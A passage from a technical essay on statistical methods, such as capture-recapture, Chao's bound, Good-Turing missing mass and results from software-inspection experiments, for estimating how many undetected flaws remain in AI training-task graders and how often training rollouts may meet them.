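Burnham and Overton's 1978 jackknife allows some flaws to be harder to find than others, without requiring anyone to classify them by difficulty. It starts from how much the count of flaws falls when one reviewer's results are removed. This loses only the flaws that nobody else found, so if exactly one reviewer found each of *Q*₁ flaws, the average loss across the *T* reviewers is *Q*₁/*T*.

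The simplest version of the jackknife treats the number of unseen flaws as proportional to 1/*T*, so that doubling the number of reviewers would halve it. A loss of *Q*₁/*T* from removing one reviewer then implies this total:

$$\hat{N} = D + \frac{T-1}{T}\,Q_1$$

Suppose five reviewers find 42 different flaws, 15 of which only one reviewer found. The jackknife estimate of the total is 42 + 0.8 × 15 = 54, so 12 flaws seem to remain. More elaborate versions also use the number of flaws that exactly two reviewers found, exactly three, and so on. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reports that most evaluations of capture-recapture methods recommend the jackknife.

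### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao derived a formula in 1987 that also uses *Q*₂, the number of flaws that exactly two reviewers found. The simplest way to understand it is to suppose at first that every reviewer has the same chance *p* of finding every flaw. If *Q*₀ is the number of flaws that nobody found, then on average:

$$\frac{Q_1}{Q_0} = \frac{Tp}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \frac{Q_2}{Q_1} = \frac{(T-1)p}{2(1-p)}$$

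Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates *p* and gives the number of unseen flaws:

$$Q_0 = \frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

If flaws differ in difficulty, the true number of unseen flaws is higher on average. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, prove this with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products. Adding *Q*₀ to the number of flaws found therefore gives an estimated lower bound on the total. In the example with five reviewers, if exactly two reviewers found 10 of the 42 flaws, the bound is:

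$$42 + \frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{15^2}{2\times 10} = 42 + 9 = 51$$

When no flaw has exactly two finders, the formula would require division by zero. Chao and Colwell then replace *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂) with *Q*₁(*Q*₁ − 1)/2.

The result is a lower bound only in expectation, so a particular estimate can exceed the true total by chance. The bound also requires independent reviewers. If five reviewers shared their notes, few flaws would be found by only one of them, and the estimated number of unseen flaws would be close to zero.

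Another approach fits a curve to the number of inspectors who found each defect. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) describes Wohlin and Runeson's version, which sorts the defects by that number and fits a decreasing exponential. The estimated total is the last position at which the curve is at or above 0.5. In one inspection with 15 defects, the inspectors found 13, and at least two people found each of those. The fitted curve was still high at the thirteenth defect and fell below 0.5 only after about the twenty-eighth, so the method estimated about 28 defects instead of 15.

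### How many reviewers the models need

Two reviewers are too few to show whether some flaws are harder to find than others. Their results give three counts: flaws found only by the first reviewer, only by the second, and by both. The Lincoln-Petersen calculation uses all three to estimate the total number of flaws and each reviewer's chance of finding one, which leaves no data to check the assumption that flaws are equally hard to find. Chao's formula doesn't help either, because it gives the same result as Lincoln-Petersen when the two reviewers find equal numbers of flaws.

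The 50 easy and 50 hard flaws show what more reviewers can add. These figures apply each formula to the average results:

| Reviewers | Flaws found | Model Mt | Chao's lower bound | Simplest jackknife | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5 | 62 | 62 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 | 67 | 68 | 76 | 79 | 100 |
| 8 | 78 | 79 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Model Mt's estimate stays close to the number of flaws already found, because under its assumptions four or eight reviewers with 45% detectability should have found nearly everything. Chao's bound is correct with eight reviewers because they have found almost all the easy flaws several times. The flaws that only one or two reviewers found are then nearly all hard ones, which are equally difficult to find, as the formula requires.

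This success depends on each reviewer having more than a tiny chance of finding a given hard flaw. If that chance were only 1%, eight reviewers would typically find all 50 easy flaws and about 4 hard ones, each hard one found by only one reviewer. Chao's bound on the total would then be about 59, even though the reviewers would have missed 46 flaws.

Biologists' handbooks recommend at least five rounds of trapping, and preferably seven or ten. Briand and colleagues point out that the handbooks give no quantitative evidence for these numbers, but their own tests also suggest that fewer than four software inspectors is too few. The 600 hours needed to review 300 tasks once would be enough to review only 60 tasks five times.

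### How confidence intervals are made

The usual interval for an estimate extends equally far in both directions. For Chapman's estimate, the standard error is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)(n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{(m+1)^2(m+2)}}$$

If the reviewers find 30 and 24 flaws, with 12 in common, the standard error is 8.4 and the interval runs from 42 to 75. The lower end equals the number of distinct flaws they found, which would mean they missed none. The upper end is probably too low, since *Estimating the size of a closed population* (2021) notes that the uncertainty is likely to be greater on the high side.

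In *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) prefer an interval calculated on a logit scale, which is asymmetric and cannot fall below the number already found. For the same data, this interval runs from about 48 to 93 flaws, which would leave between 6 and 51 still to be found.

For Chao's bound, a common method takes logarithms of the estimated number of unseen flaws, *f*. If *s* is its standard error, the 95% interval for the total runs from *D* + *f*/*C* to *D* + *fC*, where:

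$$C = \exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{f^2}\right)}\right)$$

In the example with five reviewers, *f* is 9 and *s* is about 6.2, so *C* is about 3.4 and the interval is 45 to 73. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (2002) was the first study to test such intervals on software inspection data.

Another method computes the interval from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results for a given total. The 95% interval contains every total whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

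All these intervals allow for chance but not for false assumptions. For two reviewers and the 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, the logit interval runs from about 59 to 74, far below the true total of 100.

Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* avoids these models by using earlier inspections whose true defect counts later became known. The method classifies each inspection by the share of defects the group found and by how much individual inspectors differed. For a new inspection, it gives more weight to defect totals that would put the inspection in the same class as many of the earlier ones. A training team could use this method only if it had kept such records for several earlier pools.

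### Counting flaws that affect many tasks

To apply any of these methods to graders, a team has to decide what counts as one flaw. A practical rule is that two reports describe the same flaw if one repair would fix both. In the duration task, one reviewer might write that the tests cover only hours followed by minutes, while another might submit a converter that passes despite getting "5m10s" wrong. More varied tests would fix both, so they count as one flaw. The rejection of 5400.0 is a separate flaw because it needs a different repair.

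In the inspections that Briand and colleagues studied, one defect could appear in several parts of a document, and inspectors described it differently. Two people therefore merged the duplicates across all the lists before anyone calculated an estimate.

The choice matters most when one defect affects hundreds of tasks. Suppose the 60 flaws in the main example each affect one task, except for a solution file that someone left in the sandbox of 500 tasks. How the team counts this file can change the estimate completely:

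| How the team counts | Reviewers' totals | In common | Estimate | Found | Seem to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cause | 30 and 24 | 12 | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| By task, if both reviewers found the file | 529 and 523 | 511 | 541.4 | 541 | 0.4 |
| By task, if only the first reviewer found it | 529 and 24 | 12 | 1,058 | 541 | 517 |

The true number of remaining flaws is 18 in every row, and each affects one task. Counting by task goes wrong because a reviewer who notices the file in one task can find it in all 500, so the 500 finds are not separate pieces of evidence. The team should therefore estimate the number of causes first, and can then use a script to count the tasks each known cause affects.

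The number of tasks that the 18 unseen causes affect is unknown. Multiplying 18 by the average number of tasks per known cause would probably overestimate it, because reviewers have more chances to notice a defect that appears in many tasks.

Both reviewers must also examine the same tasks. If they divide a task family between them, they can both find a fault in its shared code, but only one of them can find a wrong reference answer in a particular task. The overlap would then be too small and the estimate too high.

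### Reviewers who use the same model

Reviewers who work separately are still not independent if they use the same software to decide where to look. Suppose there are 60 flaws, and a language model flags 20 of them for both reviewers, who confirm them all. Each reviewer then independently finds half of the other 40. Each has now found 40 flaws, and 30 of these are the same, so the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 30, or about 53. Together they have found 50 different flaws, so the estimate implies that about 3 remain, when there are actually 10.

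Excluding the 20 flaws the model suggested corrects the estimate. Each reviewer found 20 others, with 10 in common, which gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, the right number. Reviewers must therefore record which flaws they found without help. The method also works only if the model's suggestions did not influence the rest of the search, for example by drawing both reviewers to the same test file.

Two different language models may not be independent reviewers either. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and human experts listed the limitations of published studies on microbes and cancer. The models tended to emphasise the same limitations, whereas the experts generally named different, complementary ones. Another language model scored the overlap, so the exact scores deserve some caution. If models that audit graders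 behave the same way, their agreement would make a pool look almost fully searched even when they all overlook the same kinds of flaw.

A team can measure how much a tool influences its reviewers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people labelled quotations, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. It measures the share of the model's suggested labels that people also chose. An audit team can similarly compare the share of a tool's findings that reviewers report when they can see the tool's output with the share they report when they cannot. Some agreement is natural because both may notice the same obvious flaws, but a much higher share when reviewers can see the output would show that the tool is guiding them.

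### What OpenAI's two reviews can show

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro appears to provide suitable data, because the agent-assisted review and the engineers examined the same 286 flagged tasks. The agent-assisted review classified 200 as broken, and the engineers classified 249 as broken. OpenAI does not report how many tasks were in both groups, but the number must be between 163 and 200. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller group, and if it were below 200 + 249 − 286 = 163, the two groups together would contain more than 286 tasks.

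| Overlap | Judged broken by at least one review | Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | 286 | 306 |
| 175 | 274 | 285 |
| 200 | 249 | 249 |

The estimate of 306 is impossible because there were only 286 tasks to judge. An overlap below 175 would therefore mean that an assumption had failed. For example, some of the flagged tasks might be false alarms, or the two reviews might tend to catch different kinds of flaw.

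OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with 74% of the categories the agents had flagged. This figure refers to types of fault, not whole tasks. If it referred to tasks, the overlap would be 148, below the minimum of 163.

At the other extreme, an overlap of 200 would suggest that no broken tasks remained among the 286. But the two reviews might agree because both found the same obvious faults. The filter's analysis could also have influenced the engineers' final labels, so only their first judgements would suit this calculation. It is also unclear how OpenAI classified the 37 tasks outside the engineers' 249, because "not broken" was not the most common label for any flagged task.

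The individual labels would be more useful than the totals. A table of the five engineers' first judgements on each task would be enough to calculate the jackknife and Chao's bound.

These estimates leave out the other 445 tasks, which neither review covered. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one user claims to have audited the whole set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That would be about 110 to 175 tasks, but someone would have to compare the two lists task by task to find out how many of them OpenAI's filter had passed.

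### Using a random sample as the second list

A team can make its two lists independent by basing one of them on a random sample. Doerfler and colleagues use this design to count cases of disease in a population of known size. In their main example, one list contains the breast cancer recurrences that hospitals in Atlanta reported, and the other comes from a random sample of 200 patients whose records the researchers checked. The hospital list doesn't have to be representative, because every patient has the same chance of entering the sample.

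For training tasks, the first list can be the flawed tasks that triage has already found. Suppose triage has found 240 of the 390 flawed tasks in the pool of 10,000. The team then reviews a random sample of 500 tasks, drawn without regard to the triage list. The sample includes 12 of the 240 known flawed tasks, and 8 of its other 488 tasks also turn out to be flawed. The triage list leaves 9,760 tasks, so the estimated total is:

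$$240 + 8\times\frac{9{,}760}{488} = 400$$

The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives the same answer, 240 × 20 / 12 = 400, as does applying the sample's 4% flaw rate to the whole pool. The standard error, however, is 86 for the random sample alone, 62 for Chapman's version and 55 for Doerfler and colleagues' formula, which takes the 240 known flawed tasks as given and estimates only the rest.

Random selection also removes the problem that some flaws are easier to find than others, provided that reviewers recognise every flaw in the tasks they open. Doerfler and colleagues assume that every case in their data is labelled correctly. If the reviewers recognised only 70% of the flawed tasks outside the triage list, they would find 5 or 6 in the sample instead of 8, and the estimate would fall to about 350.

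## Experiments with software inspectors: how accurate the estimates were

Researchers can measure the error of a capture-recapture estimate only on documents whose number of defects they already know. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used data from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals had searched requirements documents for defects. Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and later confirmed this in a longer analysis of the same data.

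### Estimates from two to six inspectors

Two of the documents, written for teaching, described a cash machine and a parking garage. They were 17 and 16 pages long and contained 29 and 27 defects, which their authors had made while writing them. The other two specified software for satellite ground stations. They were 27 pages long and contained 15 to 18 defects, which developers had discovered in later phases of development. Each document had two slightly different versions, making eight in all, and six to eight inspectors read each version without conferring.

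The true counts include only defects that somebody eventually noticed. If the documents contained others, the estimates were even further below the actual totals than reported.

Briand and colleagues formed every possible team from the people who had read the same document, including 139 pairs, 211 groups of three and 195 groups of four. For each team they calculated the relative error:

$$RE = \frac{\hat{N}-N}{N}$$

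Here *N* is the known number of defects and *N̂* is the estimate, so a negative error means that the estimate was too low. These are the median errors for the smallest teams:

| Inspectors | Model M0 (all equal) | Model Mt (skill varies) | Jackknife (difficulty varies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −36% | −45% | −52% |
| 3 | −28% | −34% | −28% |

For a document with 29 defects, an error of −52% means an estimate of 14. Briand and colleagues treated a median error of up to 20% in either direction as acceptable, so none of the six results meets that standard. Chao's estimator for defects of varying difficulty had a smaller median error, but it sometimes produced extreme overestimates. With three inspectors, the largest overestimate by any method was 1,400%, meaning the estimate was 15 times the true number.

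The jackknife did poorly with two inspectors because its formula takes the number of defects found and adds only half the number that just one inspector found. The estimate can therefore never exceed 1.5 times the number found. If the pair has found a third of the defects, the estimate can be at most half the true total.

M0, the crudest model, did best with two inspectors, probably because two of its errors partly cancelled out. Unequal skill among inspectors raises its estimate, while unequal difficulty among defects lowers both its estimate and model Mt's. Suppose one inspector finds 20 defects and the other 10, with 5 in common. Mt gives 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. M0 assumes equal skill and in effect replaces both totals with their average, which gives 15 × 15 / 5 = 45.

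With four or more inspectors, the models in which defects vary in difficulty had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife for four inspectors, and either the jackknife or Chao's estimator for five. The jackknife always gave an estimate for teams of four or more, whereas Chao's failed in about 4% of cases because no defect was found by exactly two inspectors. Models in which the inspectors' skill also varied gave no clear improvement, perhaps because these inspectors were all experienced professionals.

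Briand and colleagues also selected random subsets of 6 to 24 defects to see whether the number of defects affected the accuracy of the estimates. Above 12 defects, the median error hardly changed, but extreme overestimates became rarer.

Four inspectors is a rough minimum. Briand and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Miller in which some models worked reasonably well with three. The hundreds of teams also provide less evidence than the same number of independent teams would, because they share inspectors and come from four basic documents. For their statistical tests, the researchers therefore used one median error per document instead of treating each team as a separate result.

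### Judging the decision instead of the count

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, reached a more favourable verdict on pairs. They argued that an organisation usually needs to decide only whether to inspect a document again. It can set a threshold *Q*, the smallest share of defects that an inspection should find, and accept the inspection if:

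$$\frac{D}{\hat{N}} \geq Q$$

Suppose that two inspectors together find 20 of 30 defects, and the rule is to inspect again if they found less than 57%. An estimate of 24 defects in total is 20% too low, and it suggests that they found 83% of the defects instead of 67%. Both percentages are above the threshold, so the error doesn't affect the decision. If the inspectors find only 10 of the 30, an estimate of 90 is three times the true number but still leads to the correct decision to inspect again.

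El-Emam and Laitenberger tested this rule in a computer simulation with 30 defects per document. They simulated 1,000 inspections for each of 48 combinations of inspector skill and the mix of easy and hard defects. Their thresholds were 57%, the average share of defects found by code inspections in a literature review, and 70%.

They recommend Chapman's estimator, the corrected version of Lincoln-Petersen, because it never fails to give a result. These are its results in four of the conditions:

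| Chance that each inspector finds a defect | Share found by the pair | Median error | Correct decisions at 57% | Correct decisions at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% for all 30 | 92% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 72% for 20, 8% for 10 | 67% | −27% | 94.5% | 38% |
| 72% for 10, 8% for 20 | 41% | −53% | 2% | 6% |
| 30% for 20, 20% for 10 | 46% | −20% | 47% | 74% |

The third row is the most worrying for an audit. The inspectors find about 12 of the 30 defects, including 9 of the 10 easy ones, but the estimated total is only about 14. They seem to have found more than 80% of the defects, so the rule almost always accepts the inspection, even though it missed most of them.

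El-Emam and Laitenberger also co-wrote the NASA studies, and the two verdicts differ more in how they judge the errors than in how large the errors were. In the simulation, Chapman's median error was within 20% in only 16 of the 48 conditions and was never positive. El-Emam and Laitenberger concede that anyone looking only at these errors could conclude that the models are unusable with two inspectors. They also attribute the different verdicts to the range of conditions, since the NASA data represent only one setting.

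The case for the estimator depends on comparing it with the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice. At the 57% threshold, the estimator made more correct decisions than that practice in 39 of the 48 conditions. But always inspecting a second time would have been correct even more often in 38 of those 39.

Averaged over all 48 conditions, the estimator led to the right decision 47% of the time, compared with 24% for never reinspecting and 76% for always reinspecting. These averages weight every condition equally, although real projects would not encounter them equally often, and they leave out the cost of a second inspection. Even so, they give little support for using the overlap between two reviewers' findings to decide that an audit can stop. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe the results as not fully satisfying, because accuracy was often below 70%.

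### Why a narrow interval can miss the true number

A confidence interval may not reveal such errors, as the earlier example of easy and hard flaws showed. For the condition in the table's second row, half of the simulated estimates fell within a range of about three defects, but they clustered around 22 when the true number was 30.

A typical pair of inspectors in that condition would find 15 defects each, with 10 in common. Chapman's estimate is 22, and its usual 95% interval runs from 18 to 26, which excludes the true number of defects. An asymmetric interval of the kind used for Chao's bound would run from about 20 to 31 and barely include it.

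More defects make this problem worse. With 300 defects of the same two kinds, each inspector would find about 152, with 104 found by both. The estimate would be about 222, and even the asymmetric interval would run only from 212 to 240. The larger sample narrows the interval but leaves the estimate about a quarter too low.

### Correcting the estimate with past experience

If an estimator is usually too low, a team could try to correct it using its error on earlier documents. Briand and colleagues tested the simplest correction:

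$$\tilde{N} = \frac{\hat{N}}{1+\text{median past error}}$$

If past estimates were typically 40% too low, the team would divide the new one by 0.6. The method fails when the size of the error varies between documents. An estimate that was originally 60% too low would still be 33% too low after the correction, and one that was only 10% too low would become 50% too high.

Briand and colleagues corrected the estimate for each document using the estimation errors on the other seven. The median error across documents moved close to zero, but the estimates for individual documents often remained too low or became too high. The correction also multiplied the variance of the jackknife's errors by 3.7 with two inspectors and by 1.8 with three. They concluded that this kind of correction does not work.

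Another approach uses experience to group the defects before estimating. Briand and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in which people looked for 38 spelling and grammar mistakes planted in a text. The ordinary estimate was too low. The researchers then made separate estimates for the mistakes found by more than 40% of the readers and for the rest. This reduced the error, but the total was still too low.

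The researchers also tried putting all the mistakes that only one inspector found into a separate group, and this version overestimated the total. Such a group has no overlap between inspectors, which pushes its estimate up. The result therefore depended on how the researchers divided the mistakes into groups.

In 1998 Runeson and Wohlin used earlier inspections to set such values for C programs with 16 to 35 defects. Their estimates were significantly better than those of the ordinary model Mt, which consistently overestimated the number of defects in this experiment. They attributed the overestimates to the inspectors having found nearly all the defects. Past experience can therefore help, but a correction learned from inspections that missed many defects would have made Mt's estimates worse.

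The curve-fitting method described in the previous section does not clearly avoid these problems. Briand and colleagues report that its original version was not significantly better than model Mt.

### Asking inspectors how much they found

A simpler method is to ask each inspector what share of the defects they think they found. If an inspector found 15 defects and thinks that is 75% of them, the estimated total is 15/0.75 = 20. This method works with only one inspector, and the team doesn't need to match findings between inspectors.

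El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, tested this with 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Each developer used a checklist to look for defects in one of three C programs, which were 375 to 666 lines long and contained 8, 10 and 11 known defects. The program's author or another experienced developer had planted most of these defects, choosing ones typical of those found in testing.

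The median error was zero. Half of the guesses implied totals between 25% too low and 21% too high, or between 7.5 and 12 for a program with 10 defects. One developer, who usually worked on a different platform, greatly underestimated the share of defects he or she had found, so the implied total was far too high. The researchers found no significant relationship between a developer's experience and the accuracy of the guess.

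This looks much better than the results for pairs of inspectors at NASA, but the two studies used different people, documents and defects. El Emam and colleagues did not calculate capture-recapture estimates for their own data, so there is no direct comparison. The developers were also taking part in a training exercise and might have guessed how many defects an instructor would plant in a short program, a clue that reviewers of graders would not have.

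El Emam and colleagues also tested using the guesses to decide whether to inspect again. At almost every threshold, this did at least as well as never reinspecting, and it did considerably better at strict thresholds. The comparison again leaves out always reinspecting.

Pressure can also distort guesses. A reviewer whose team is behind schedule may claim to have found more of the defects than is likely. El Emam and colleagues suggest holding people accountable for their estimates and using guesses mainly as a starting point or as prior information in a Bayesian estimate. An audit team could collect guesses with almost no extra effort by adding one question to each review form, as long as reviewers answered it before seeing one another's findings.

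### Planting known flaws

Besides measuring detectability, planted flaws can give an estimate of the total without a second reviewer. If a team plants *S* flaws and a reviewer finds *s* of them along with *r* real ones, the estimated number of real flaws is:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{rS}{s}$$

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate with the planted flaws as the marked animals. Suppose the team plants 40 flaws, and the reviewer finds 28 of them and 42 real ones. The reviewer seems to detect 70% of flaws, so the estimated total of real flaws is 42 × 40 / 28 = 60, and 18 seem to remain undetected.

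The formula assumes that planted and real flaws are equally easy to find. If the reviewer detects a share *d*ₚ of planted flaws and a share *d*ᵣ of real ones, the estimate comes out at about:

$$N\times\frac{d_r}{d_p}$$

If the reviewer in the example detects only 50% of real flaws, there are 84 real flaws, and 42 remain instead of 18. Planting more flaws would make the estimate of *d*ₚ more precise, but it would not reveal that the reviewer detects real flaws at a lower rate than planted ones.

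Briand and colleagues cite Musa and colleagues' warning that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. At Bosch, El Emam and colleagues tried to reduce the difference by planting defects that developers had found before. This makes the planted defects more realistic, but it excludes the flaws that everyone has missed, which the team most wants to count.

The Bosch experiment also shows that a list of planted defects can be incomplete. When a developer reported a real defect that was not on the list, the researchers added it and checked all the other reports again. An audit team should likewise investigate unexpected findings instead of counting them as false alarms.

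A team can plant realistic flaws in graders by restoring versions from before a repair. For example, it could remove the tests that closed a loophole or put a leaked solution file back into a sandbox. It should do this in a separate copy of the tasks so that the flaws don't reach training.

### What carries over to graders

No published study appears to have tested capture-recapture on the graders of training tasks. The evidence comes from requirements documents, short programs and simulations, most of which had 8 to 38 defects.

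The tendency to underestimate probably carries over to graders, because it follows mathematically whenever independent reviewers tend to find the same easy flaws. The size of the error may be different, and nobody has measured how much grader flaws differ in difficulty or what share of them a typical reviewer finds. The jackknife can also overestimate. Briand and colleagues report that it did so severely in a 1993 simulation by Vander Wiel and Votta with five inspectors and 100 defects.

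Reviewers of graders can demonstrate a flaw by running a solution, whereas the inspectors at NASA had only text to study. Such demonstrations remove many false alarms and make it easier to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw, but they don't make obscure flaws easier to think of.

The size of the pool is a greater obstacle, because no reviewer can read 10,000 tasks the way each NASA inspector could read a whole document. With four reviewers per task and two hours per review, 600 hours cover 75 tasks. If 3.9% of the pool is flawed, a random sample of 75 would contain about three flawed tasks, far fewer than the dozen or so defects at which the NASA estimates became fairly stable.

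Capture-recapture is therefore more practical for tasks that triage has already marked as suspicious. If 30% of those are flawed, a set of 75 would contain about 22 flawed tasks, which is similar to the defect counts at NASA. The estimate would apply only to those 75 tasks.

The comparison with documents is also less direct because tasks share code, so one fault can affect hundreds of them. The team would still have to count the faults instead of the affected tasks.

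A team could test the method on graders by copying the design of the NASA experiments. Maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 repaired 28 tasks, 19 of which had faults not caused by later changes outside the benchmark. The team could restore the original versions of those 19 tasks, mix them with 41 others that seem sound, and have five people who do not know what was repaired review all 60. At two hours per review, this would take 600 hours. The team could then compare the estimates from every group of two or more reviewers with the known faults to see how many reviewers are needed for graders. The result might be too optimistic, because the maintainers used language models to find many of the faults, and the count would miss flaws that both models and people overlook.

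## Estimating the chance that training meets an unknown flaw

Suppose one pool of tasks still has ten unknown flaws, and the model runs into each one once in a million rollouts. Another pool has only one unknown flaw, but the model runs into it once in a hundred rollouts. Over the next 50,000 rollouts in each pool, the ten flaws together would affect half a rollout on average, and the single flaw would affect about 500. Capture-recapture estimates the number of flaws, so it would make the first pool look ten times worse.

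Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, make the same point about software. Ten defects that users can reach only through an obscure menu affect fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen.

The number of flaws may have no useful limit. In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues from the theory of computing that modern software always contains more vulnerabilities to find, and the same may be true of graders. But even unlimited flaws do little harm if the model almost never exploits them.

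Missing mass measures this directly. It is the probability that the next observation shows a kind of flaw not seen before.

### From kinds seen once to kinds never seen

Suppose that each rollout shows exactly one kind of behaviour, which is either a particular exploit or "no exploit". If kind *u* has a probability *p* of appearing in any given rollout, the missing mass is the sum of these probabilities over all the kinds that have not appeared yet:

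$$M = \sum_{u\ \text{unseen}} p_u$$

Nobody knows these probabilities, but the record contains a clue. Remove one rollout and ask whether its kind appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, that rollout would have been a surprise to someone who had seen all the others. This is true only of kinds seen exactly once, called singletons. With *f*₁ singletons among *n* rollouts, the share of rollouts that would have been surprises is:

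$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

The algebra confirms the reasoning. A kind with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* independent rollouts with probability *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by *n* gives:

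$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_u p_u(1-p_u)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the chance that a kind stays unseen for *n* − 1 rollouts and then appears in the next one. On average, the estimate therefore equals the missing mass after *n* − 1 rollouts and is slightly higher than the missing mass after *n*. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) bounds this average excess at 1/*n*.

Suppose reviewers fully check 40,000 rollouts and find five kinds of exploit that appear once each. The estimated chance that a further rollout shows a new kind is 5/40,000, or one in 8,000, which is about six rollouts in the next 50,000. Some of the six may show the same new exploit, so the number of new kinds could be smaller. The formula does not count kinds of exploit that appeared twice or more.

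The estimate is rough because it is based on only five singletons. If singletons are rare, independent events, the 95% upper bound on their expected number is about 10.5, or about 13 rollouts in the next 50,000. With no singletons, the estimate would be zero, but the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 3/40,000, or about four rollouts in 50,000.

### When reviewers check only flagged rollouts

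The calculation requires someone to check all 40,000 rollouts, which would take over 3,300 hours at five minutes each. If an automatic monitor instead flags 2,000 rollouts and reviewers find five singletons among them, dividing 5 by 2,000 gives a 0.25% chance that the next flagged rollout shows a new kind of flaw, but this figure doesn't apply to rollouts in general.

Dividing by 40,000 gives 0.0125% again, but this treats the 38,000 unread rollouts as containing no exploits. If they contain 15 more kinds that occurred once each, the correct estimate is 20/40,000, or 25 rollouts in the next 50,000 instead of six. The estimate can also be too high. If the model used an exploit 30 times and the monitor flagged only one of those rollouts, the exploit would be miscounted as a singleton.

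Reviewers could instead check 2,000 rollouts chosen at random. The estimate would then apply to the whole run, but it would be coarse, because each singleton would add 0.05 percentage points. Even with no singletons, the upper bound would be 0.15%, or 75 rollouts in 50,000. A language model could read all 40,000 rollouts, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of exploit the model can recognise.

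Reviewers also have to record how often each exploit occurs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas reject public bug archives as data because people usually file a defect once, no matter how many users met it. A training team that opened one ticket per exploit and ignored later cases would have the same problem, because every exploit would look like a singleton. The team can recover the missing counts by searching its training logs for each known exploit.

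### Species discovery in software testing

Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a fuzzer to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code. The Good-Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input takes a new path.

If no input has crashed the program so far, any input that would crash it must belong to a species nobody has seen. The probability that the next input crashes the program therefore can't exceed the missing mass.

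Böhme illustrates the method with a week-long test of an image library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once:

$$\frac{447}{63{,}600{,}000} \approx 0.000007$$

At the fuzzer's speed, that meant a new path about every 1.6 minutes. After 24 hours, only 95 of 124.8 million inputs had taken a path that no other input took, so the expected wait for a new path had grown to about 15 minutes. No crash occurred during the week.

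The time since the last new path, a simpler measure, would have been misleading. It was almost 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, which suggests that discoveries were speeding up when they were slowing down. A team that stops its audit because "nobody has found a new exploit since Tuesday" relies on the same unstable measure.

The number of paths was harder to estimate than the chance of finding one. After 12 hours, Chao's lower bound implied a total of about 6,400 paths. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408.

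Böhme's method assumes that the probability of each species stays roughly constant during the test. Its results apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the checking software can detect. In training, they would likewise apply only to behaviours the current model can produce and exploits reviewers can recognise.

Böhme tested the estimators on six open-source programs, running the fuzzer AFL ten times on each for 100 hours. He reported reasonably low bias and good precision, and both improved with more inputs. He also cites a proof that the Good-Turing estimate's mean squared error is below 1/*n*. For 40,000 rollouts, however, this allows a typical error of up to 0.5 percentage points, 40 times the estimate in the example, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for rare exploits.

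### Searches that adapt to what they find

AFL changes the probabilities as it runs. When an input reaches new code, AFL saves it and generates variations of it, so nearby code becomes easier to reach. An error that was almost impossible to trigger at the start of a test may become fairly likely later.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for a fixed search systematically and substantially understate the risk in such adaptive searches. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have to run the test orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk reaches that level.

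Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested eight programs with both fixed and adaptive searches. Under a fixed search, the Good-Turing estimate was usually too high, because one input can reach many pieces of code at once. In their example, the hundredth input enters a large unexplored part of a program and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

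They correct this by counting the inputs that contain at least one singleton, instead of counting the singletons. The illustration has three such inputs, so the estimate is 3%. For the database program SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell to one in a thousand after 6.4 minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after 7.2 minutes, and the original estimate after almost six hours. A rollout that shows three new exploits should likewise count once.

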